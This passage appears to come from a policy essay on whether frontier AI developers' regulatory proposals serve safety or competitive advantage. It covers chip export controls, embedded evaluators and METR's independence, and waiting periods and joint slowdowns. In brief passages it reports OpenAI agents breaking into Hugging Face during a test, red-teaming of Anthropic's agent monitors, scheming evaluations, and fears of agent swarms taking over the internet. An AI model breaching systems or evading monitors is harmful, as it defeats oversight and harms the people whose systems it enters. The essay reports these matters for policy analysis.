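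That October, OpenAI made a milder request in a letter to the White House (Lehane, 2025). It recommended that CAISI regularly compare foreign AI systems with American ones, and that agencies publish advisories for government buyers and operators of critical infrastructure. An advisory does not forbid anything, though a cautious hospital or power company might treat it as a ban. OpenAI also asked for looser export rules for its own safety work. Testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons can count as an export if a foreign employee takes part, and OpenAI wanted a general authorisation in place of individual licences.

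The procurement proposal in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint names no country. Federal agencies would have to keep frontier systems off government devices unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and in sensitive settings they could not buy products that rely on unevaluated models. The evaluation would cover the deployed system, including its safeguards, so an American company could in principle add safeguards to a Chinese open-weight model and have the combination tested. OpenAI does not say who would decide which evaluations to recognise. It already gives its models to CAISI for testing, so the rule would burden it very little. OpenAI also asks the government to strengthen export controls and "close known loopholes", without listing them.

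Anthropic has concentrated on chips. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy there, told the Senate in December 2025 that among compute, energy and talent, China "meaningfully lags only on compute" (Chhabra 2025). China added far more generating capacity than the United States in 2024, 429 gigawatts compared with 51, according to Lehane's letter. If chips are China's only serious shortage, restricting them is the obvious way to slow it down.

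At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced Nvidia chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In May, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies set the norms for AI. In the other, the United States has left the loopholes open and Chinese companies have caught up. By July, Chinese laboratories had narrowed the gap, and Anthropic was blaming unauthorised distillation for their speed and again urging tighter controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports this from Washington's perspective.

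In his June essay, Amodei called for democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny both to adversaries. He was more specific in his essay of 30 November. Infocom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese remote access to data centres, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, and take stricter measures against distillation.

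He asked Congress to attach three bills to the annual defence authorisation act, which nearly always passes. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips, much as it can block sales of weapons. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. These bills correspond closely to the routes in the table above. None of them requires Anthropic to test a model, publish a report or delay a release.

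### What the proposers give up

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice voluntarily in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it does not sell Claude, even if the companies operated elsewhere. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". A loss of $200 million would be 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, forty times the share that Erickson's hypothetical audit would cost a developer of that size.

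Anthropic said such companies could be forced to share data with Chinese intelligence services or could use Claude to develop competing models, so refusing to serve them protected its product as well as national security. If Congress later ordered every American developer to refuse these customers, the law would add almost no burden for Anthropic, which had already given them up, while a competitor that still served them would lose the sales.

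Amodei cites Anthropic's record more generally, writing in November that it had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission at many points. Mowshowitz partly agrees, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic did make a real sacrifice in this case, but a company can do that and still gain from restrictions on its competitors.

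Chip controls cost Nvidia far more. When the government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules, Nvidia forecast that the restriction would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the quarter ending July 2025. It still expected $45 billion in sales that quarter, so the forecast loss was about 15% of what it would otherwise have sold. Nvidia's opposition to tighter controls is therefore no better evidence about national security than Anthropic's support for them.

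Anthropic buys computing power from companies that use Nvidia's chips, so it risks annoying an important supplier by supporting export controls. In 2025, after Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which suggests that the quarrel did little damage. Anthropic also trains models on chips from Google and Amazon, so offending Nvidia is less risky for it than for a developer with no alternative.

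The controls might even save American developers money. While advanced chips are scarce, any chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China is available to other buyers. If this lowered the price of computing power by 2%, a developer that spends $10 billion a year on it would save $200 million, about what Anthropic may have given up by refusing Chinese-owned customers. The actual effect on prices is unknown, and it would shrink if Nvidia ordered fewer chips from its manufacturer.

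Chinese retaliation falls mostly on companies other than the AI developers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China, so China has no sales of theirs to block. It has accused Nvidia of breaking Chinese antitrust law and discouraged Chinese companies from buying its chips. In October 2025 it announced broad limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, then suspended many of them in a truce. Such limits could raise the cost of new data centres. In his letter that month, Lehane asked for a national reserve of rare earths, copper and other materials, and warned that critical equipment for data centres and the power grid already took more than two years to arrive. OpenAI's enormous building programme makes it more exposed to this kind of retaliation than a developer that rents all its computing power.

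Restrictions on Chinese models themselves would raise costs for American customers. American models are up to thirty times as expensive, so a startup that spends $100,000 a year on a Chinese model might have to spend $3 million after switching. The extra $2.9 million would be about 14.5% of revenue for a startup that brings in $20 million a year. A general ban would impose this cost on many more startups than OpenAI's procurement rule, which would affect only those that sell to sensitive parts of the government and cannot get their model evaluated.

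### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

The best evidence that chip controls hurt their targets comes from one of them, DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, though a founder might prefer to blame a foreign government for his difficulties.

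The United States also has about nine times as much computing power as China, according to Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Some of that gap would exist without export controls, because American companies have spent more on data centres and started with better chip designers.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Chinese hardware is to American hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-6 Astra, but the remote-access regulation issued around the time of Kimi's release can hardly have affected its developers much, so the result is better evidence about the older, leakier controls. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind overall and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans.

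Distillation is only one way a laboratory can benefit from following its rivals. A laboratory six months behind can also read about methods already shown to work, buy similar training data for less, or benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Even perfect enforcement against distillation would therefore not double the American lead, because Chinese developers would still have these other advantages.

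The stricter enforcement of late 2026 may be having an effect. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation were noticeably slowing Chinese progress within weeks. That is a very short time to judge by, since developers can keep using the chips and data they already have. The column adds that the American lead was already widening before the new measures, which makes it harder to credit them with the slowdown.

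It is also unclear how long the stricter approach will last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* contrasts enforcing the controls firmly with offering to relax them in negotiations with China, and says a middle path is more likely. A Chinese developer that expects the controls to loosen in a year may wait instead of redesigning its software for Huawei's chips.

### The security case and its critics

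Amodei supports the controls mainly for reasons of national power. He argues that if AI becomes the equivalent of a country of geniuses, a government could assign millions of them to weapons, military strategy and intelligence. A country three years behind might then be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to have that advantage because he thinks AI could also make dictatorships permanent. In November he added that a secure lead would let American companies develop their models more carefully.

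The argument applies to Chinese developers because of the government they answer to. A Moonshot model that passed every safety test would still add to China's power, so chip controls don't exempt cautious companies. The testing laws Amodei proposes for the United States are different because a rival can satisfy them by making a safe model.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) says the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. He also sees a tension in Amodei's position, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those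 other factors, there is less reason to assume that the American government would still control its own AI.

Bauschard's objection is strong if the lead is a few months in today's models. It is weaker if the lead is three years, as in Amodei's example of the swordsmen, but Amodei then has to show that export controls could produce a gap that large. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest a much smaller one.

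Other critics think the controls could backfire. The Hindustan Times column defends the old policy of letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad, arguing that it kept their business away from China's own chipmakers and perhaps let American officials see what they were doing. Delo similarly suggests that access through providers able to switch off the system in an emergency would give Washington more leverage. Strict controls give up this leverage to create a chip shortage for Chinese developers now. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon Chinese factories could make up the shortage, and the projection for Huawei suggests it will not be soon.

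### Why a burden of zero proves little

A selfish American developer would want a rule that raises its rival's costs but not its own. In the two-firm market used earlier to explain rising costs, a rule that adds 6 to the rival's unit cost and nothing to the proposer's raises the proposer's profit from 400 to 484 and lowers the rival's from 400 to 256.

A developer that cared only about national security would ask for the same restriction. Its aim would be to limit what the Chinese government can obtain, and Anthropic is not a Chinese company, so there is no reason for the restriction to burden Anthropic. Adding a burden on American developers to make the rule look fairer would not weaken China. Whatever the proposer's motive, the rule places no burden on the proposer and a large one on the rival. Comparing those burdens, which was useful for thresholds and audits, therefore cannot show whether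 the motive here is national security or competitive advantage.

The timing of Anthropic's requests is slightly more informative. Amodei was arguing for tighter controls before DeepSeek became famous. A year later at Davos, he said Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). If so, Anthropic had little to gain then from restricting Chinese companies, although an executive who expects AI to improve quickly might well act before a rival becomes dangerous. By November 2026, Chinese models were good and very cheap, and the same request had become much more valuable to Anthropic.

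People with no models to sell also support the controls. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China. They wrote this after a scandal led Huang to resign from Nvidia for eleven days. The House's 369 votes for the remote-access bill also suggest that concern about China extends well beyond Anthropic's lobbyists.

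Fear of Chinese power most directly supports the chip controls. A ban on private use of Chinese open-weight models would need a different justification, because an American company running one on its own servers gives China no chips. A ban would also immediately remove cheaper competitors. Amodei publicly opposed such a ban in July 2026, when Anthropic had more to gain from one than ever before.

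## Developers' part in setting standards and choosing testers

When a law requires safety tests, someone has to decide what the tests measure, what result is good enough and who runs them. Developers were doing much of this work before any legislature required a test. A company that helps make these decisions can gain an advantage that isn't reflected in its compliance costs.

Suppose two developers have equally good ways of catching a model that misbehaves. The first checks the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and the second looks for warning signs in the model's internal calculations. If the official standard accepts only checks of written reasoning, the first developer changes nothing, while the second spends $30 million on a system it doesn't need. An engineer on the committee that writes the standard can at least argue that both methods should count.

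Examiners also rely on developers for evidence. In spring 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. Some of the evidence came from Anthropic's surveys of how its staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more precise answer options. A company that designs the survey can influence the review's conclusion even if the reviewer is honest.

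### Which developers take part

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to agree on safety practices among themselves, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members compare methods for testing models for dangerous abilities and publish some of those methods, which regulators with few specialists of their own can then use.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor 21 months before Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs with CAISI. In autumn 2024, the predecessor and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI has tested them without an agreement, but DeepSeek doesn't get the regular contact with the testers that partners do.

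Independent experts wrote several drafts of the European Union's code of practice over about nine months and took comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that refuses has to show this some other way.

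Birhane, Angius and colleagues write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. If so, the code became less demanding for every company that signed it, Mistral as well as Google. That would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture rather than a barrier against competitors.

The newest type of outside tester is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI followed within days. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. That promise is weaker because an external auditor doesn't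 have to work inside the company.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Testing agreement with CAISI | EU code of practice | Outside evaluators, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | August 2024 | Signed | Embedded |
| OpenAI | Founder | August 2024 | Signed | Promised to embed them; contracts unfinished in October |
| Google | Founder | May 2026 | Signed | Signed the White House pledge |
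| Microsoft | Founder | May 2026 | Signed | Did not sign the pledge |
| Meta | Joined in 2024 | None known | Refused | Signed the White House pledge |
| xAI | Not a member | May 2026 | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed the White House pledge |
| Mistral | Not a member | None known | Signed | Did not sign the pledge |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Not members | None known | Did not sign | Did not sign the pledge |

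Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all the standards and testing efforts covered here, while the Chinese developers take part in none. A company's absence doesn't prove that it was shut out, since Meta chose to refuse the European code. But whatever the reason, an absent developer leaves its competitors to explain to officials what a reasonable test looks like.

### Evaluators inside the companies

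Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

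METR's arrangement is stricter. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company, with company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the models' architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has cut too much.

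Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the claim about control did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Anthropic therefore decides which evaluators get the freedom to publish that METR has, and a new one might not get it.

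The companies' main worry was that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One remedy under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but could disadvantage rivals, because very few organisations can do the work. If a law required every developer to have an embedded evaluator, and the leading developers already had exclusive agreements with the best ones, others might have to wait or accept a less credible evaluator. Anthropic does not seem to have insisted on exclusivity with METR. Clubic explains that Anthropic withholds architectural details because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

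OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had recently dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. This could hamper evaluations, because even an evaluator with a company laptop needs employees to answer questions.

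### What studies of industry influence have found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about a broader list of ways companies influence policy. They spoke mostly with American academics and think-tank staff, but also with one current and one former congressional staffer, and held four of the interviews in Europe. They contacted nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. In each 40-to-60-minute interview, they showed the expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

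| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money, jobs or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
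| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles and close ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political money and favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Developers can help set the agenda by proposing a default standard before officials have one. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that announcements like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. METR, which would later evaluate Anthropic, says it helped propose such policies. It described the idea in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its own policy. Two years later, California required every large frontier developer to publish a document of the same kind, so Anthropic and METR had both helped shape what became a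 legal duty.

The former congressional staffer thought a large company might want its existing practices written into regulation to force competitors "to be operating at that level". But only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were sceptical. One thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said developers weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't found a way to make money from AI. That reason is now out of date, given Anthropic's revenue since then.

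Some interviewees also worried about testers and standards committees. Auditors go to the same conferences as the companies they assess and may come to think like them. Large companies can afford to send more people to standards meetings, and one expert suspected that some companies were deliberately delaying the committees' work.

The counts show in how many interviews experts raised each channel after a prompt, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The sample was small and not random. A channel that operates entirely in private might have a low count because the experts never see it.

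Birhane and colleagues studied news reports instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and helped develop a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from bribery to setting standards through industry consortia. The researchers then applied the list to 100 articles, 25 drawn at random from those the experts had collected and 75 taken from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the AI Act. They counted 249 instances and found at least one mechanism in 89 of the articles.

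These totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers read and what they counted. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but 3% of the Reuters articles. The researchers counted sponsoring events and complaining publicly about unfair rules, even if no policy changed as a result. Two people labelled each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

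Their sample also ends in March 2025, more than a year before Anthropic asked for a regulator with a veto. The most common argument in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, so the study is mostly about companies resisting rules. It cannot show whether a company that asks for rules is trying to handicap its competitors. To find that out, someone would have to compare successive drafts of a standard with what each company asked for, then work out which companies had to change their practices.

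### METR's independence

Sacks has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. Many of the ties exist, though several are to Anthropic's competitors. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop safety tests. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Barnes has written that she made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of her OpenAI shares.

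METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article that draws on the New York Post, says that Christiano was once Amodei's housemate. METR's staff also include former Anthropic employees.

METR's financial ties to developers are less direct. It takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, and some donors to AI safety own shares in Anthropic.

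Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR through two charities, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without checking it. Moskovitz says that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit, while Coefficient Giving's chief executive says they did not literally go to his organisation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

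METR's incomplete list of supporters names neither organisation, but it includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has mostly distributed Jaan Tallinn's money. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

A donor with a large stake would have an interest in a favourable review. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz's donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, that is up to $7.7 billion, so a 1% rise in the share price could add $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. But this interest would bias METR's work only if the donor pressed for leniency, or if METR's staff guessed what the donor wanted and supplied it. Bass traces the money but does not establish that either happened.

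METR depends more directly on access. Developers give it free use of their models and let it see private information, and an offended company could stop doing either. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had approval over which of their non-public evidence it published. As a safeguard, METR reports on what developers withhold. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions, including whether Anthropic had good reasons for them and whether they were fair to the public. METR also promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

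METR's published work doesn't appear to favour Anthropic. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Its *Updates* lists six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and safety work between January and early November 2026, compared with two for OpenAI and none devoted to Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic has therefore had more scrutiny from METR than its competitors have, and more practice at dealing with it.

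Critics also disagree about which way testing is biased. Bass suspects METR of going easy on Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Sacks in 2025 called tests for scheming, which check whether a model will secretly misbehave, "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". His objection is that the tests make models look too dangerous. Either bias could help Anthropic, because alarming results build support for regulation and lenient results would help the company comply with it.

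CAISI could check METR's findings by examining the same model separately and comparing the results, but a disagreement might only reflect the limits of current evaluation methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the situation is "a mess" and that results become less reliable as evaluators move from testing single models to testing groups of them.

### Keeping developers' knowledge without giving them control

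Governments can't simply exclude developers from this work. Officials lack the expertise, and nobody outside a company can see how it trains a model unless the company shows them. For this reason, Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, although they worry about industry influence. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, and the main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

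A law could take the choice of evaluator away from AI developers too. Developers would pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire evaluators and assign them to companies at random. The fund need not be expensive, since everything METR raised in six months equals about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate in May.

The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that some of their readings would be rechecked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

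This is good evidence against letting companies pick and pay their own auditors, but AI would be a harder case. Many firms can measure smoke from a chimney, but with only three or four AI evaluators to choose from, random assignment would change little. An embedded evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems, so frequent rotation would waste effort. A judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

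Licensing could increase the number of evaluators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. Officials could then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Hadfield and Clark recognise that a regulator might help its customers cheat, so they want government to have enough money to oversee the regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that having many private regulators with overlapping duties would make capture less likely, but does not claim to have solved the problem. Developers who could choose among licensed regulators would still have reason to pick a lenient one, so licensing works better if regulators are assigned to developers at random.

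Government examiners would depend least on developers' money. But they would need skills that developers pay extremely well for, and some of Wei and colleagues' experts expected more officials to leave for industry once AI rules were in force. Ball warns that frontier companies could capture a central regulator, and that professions threatened by AI, such as lawyers and teachers, might also try to use the regulator to protect themselves.

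Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture. If Congress let a public body choose instead, Anthropic's costs would hardly change, but it could no longer decide who examines it or which evaluators may publish without its approval. Anthropic's position on that change would be better evidence of its motives than its willingness to pay for an evaluator.

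## Waiting periods and joint slowdowns

Amodei's plan for slowing the industry begins with evaluators working inside companies, where they can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. A limit on speed could cost a frontier developer far more than an audit, because customers pay extra for the best model and another company may soon have it. But if the limit also slows its competitors, the leader might stay ahead with less effort.

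### The two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, since about that summer, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

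His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with the essay, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He apparently expected strong rules to ruin the companies asking for them, while Sacks, his former adviser, expected the rules to protect those companies.

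The second essay, on 30 November, was more specific. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, after a developer trains a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". During that period, the developer could not use the model to improve future frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt. The developer could still use its older models for research and, unlike under a delay before release, sell the new one.

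Amodei also wants the government to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless their safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no figures for the levels.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

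OpenAI has made its own proposals. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in a blog post for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*). Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI also published figures in November on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and suggested using perplexity to measure the industry's pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure is better.

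### A leader and a follower four months behind

Suppose two developers each need six months to build a new model with the help of the previous one. The leader finishes its first model at month 0, and the follower matches it at month 4. A 90-day wait adds three months to the next round of development if research stops completely during the wait. The table shows the month each developer finishes each model.

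| Model | No wait: leader / follower | Every covered developer waits: leader / follower | Only models that advance the frontier wait: leader / follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 |
| Second | 6 / 10 | 9 / 13 | 9 / 10 |
| Third | 12 / 16 | 18 / 22 | 18 / 16 |
| Fourth | 18 / 22 | 27 / 31 | 24 / 25 |

If every covered developer has to wait after each new model, the leader loses a third of its speed but stays four months ahead. This is the frozen lead that critics complain about. The follower still gains a little, because it now spends four months of every nine with the weaker model instead of four of every six.

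If the wait applies only to models that beat everything already available, the gap closes. The follower's first model only equals the leader's, so the follower can use it immediately. The follower is one month behind with its second model and two months ahead with its third. Then the follower has to wait and the original leader doesn't, and the lead switches with each new model.

Amodei's clause leaves open which of these he means, because it doesn't say what "significantly greater capabilities" are measured against. If regulators compare a model with the same developer's previous one, nearly every developer waits and their order stays the same, but if they compare it with the best model anywhere, followers catch up. Anthropic's own rule seems to use the second comparison, since it covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies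 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). But a 14-day wait would close a four-month gap by only half a month per model, so the follower would need more than four years to catch up.

These figures probably overstate the effect of any wait, because older models can keep helping with research. If research continued at half speed during the 90 days, the follower would overtake the leader with the fourth model instead of the third. A wait also slows a developer more if it has handed more of its research to AI. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, so a competitor whose engineers still write most of their own code would lose less from the same wait.

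Amodei's plan to block models that are too capable for their safeguards would close the gap in a different way. The leader would reach the limit first and have to stop. If it took more than four months to improve its safeguards, the follower would catch up, and whichever developer satisfied the agency first could go ahead with the next model. Anthropic might do well under this plan. According to Diario TI, it has moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to add more than 100 people, including some who led work on capabilities. A rule that rewards good safety research therefore suits Anthropic, although someone worried about dangerous models would also want to create that incentive.

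A limit based on OpenAI's measure could favour a leader the most. If a law capped how fast each developer's perplexity could fall, and the leader always improved at the maximum rate, the follower could never catch up.

### What the leader gets from a slowdown

The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (June 2026) called it "pretty convenient" for competitors to pause while Anthropic had billions of dollars coming in, since that revenue would continue during a pause. Amodei's September essay offers some support for this suspicion. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", terms that would keep the leading company in first place.

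A joint slowdown could also save money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. For example, the leader and the follower might each spend $10 billion a year on training, largely to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $7 billion and neither loses customers, each saves $3 billion a year. A developer that made the cut alone would save the same amount but might lose far more in sales. With a joint slowdown, customers would wait longer for better models.

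A waiting period that keeps AI developers in their current ranking benefits Anthropic only if it is ahead when the period starts. Some critics say Anthropic wants to preserve its lead, while others say it wants to stop Google, which has begun to overtake it. A wait for every covered developer would help preserve Anthropic's lead, but would keep it behind Google if Google were already ahead. A wait only for models that advance the frontier would help stop Google, but Anthropic would lose its own lead if it still had one. Critics who make both accusations about the same clause have to explain which version they think Congress would pass.

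Neither version protects an American leader from a developer outside American law. In November, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese developer is seven months behind and ignores the wait, and the American leader loses three months per model, the lead would shrink to one month after two more models and disappear with the third. Customers could then switch to the Chinese developer, and the American companies could not raise their prices. Amodei pairs the slowdown with tighter export controls partly for this reason. Controls that kept the Chinese developer seven months behind would make the waiting period more valuable to Anthropic as well as safer for the United States.

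### Why the companies can't just agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. In the two-firm market used earlier, each firm sells 20 units and earns 400. If both agreed to sell only 15, the price would rise from 60 to 70 and each would earn 450.

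Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks much like an illegal agreement, because competitors would be promising each other to stop developing and releasing products. A developer can lawfully pause alone, because that involves no agreement, but this does little good if the others carry on. The features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also help prove in court that an illegal agreement existed.

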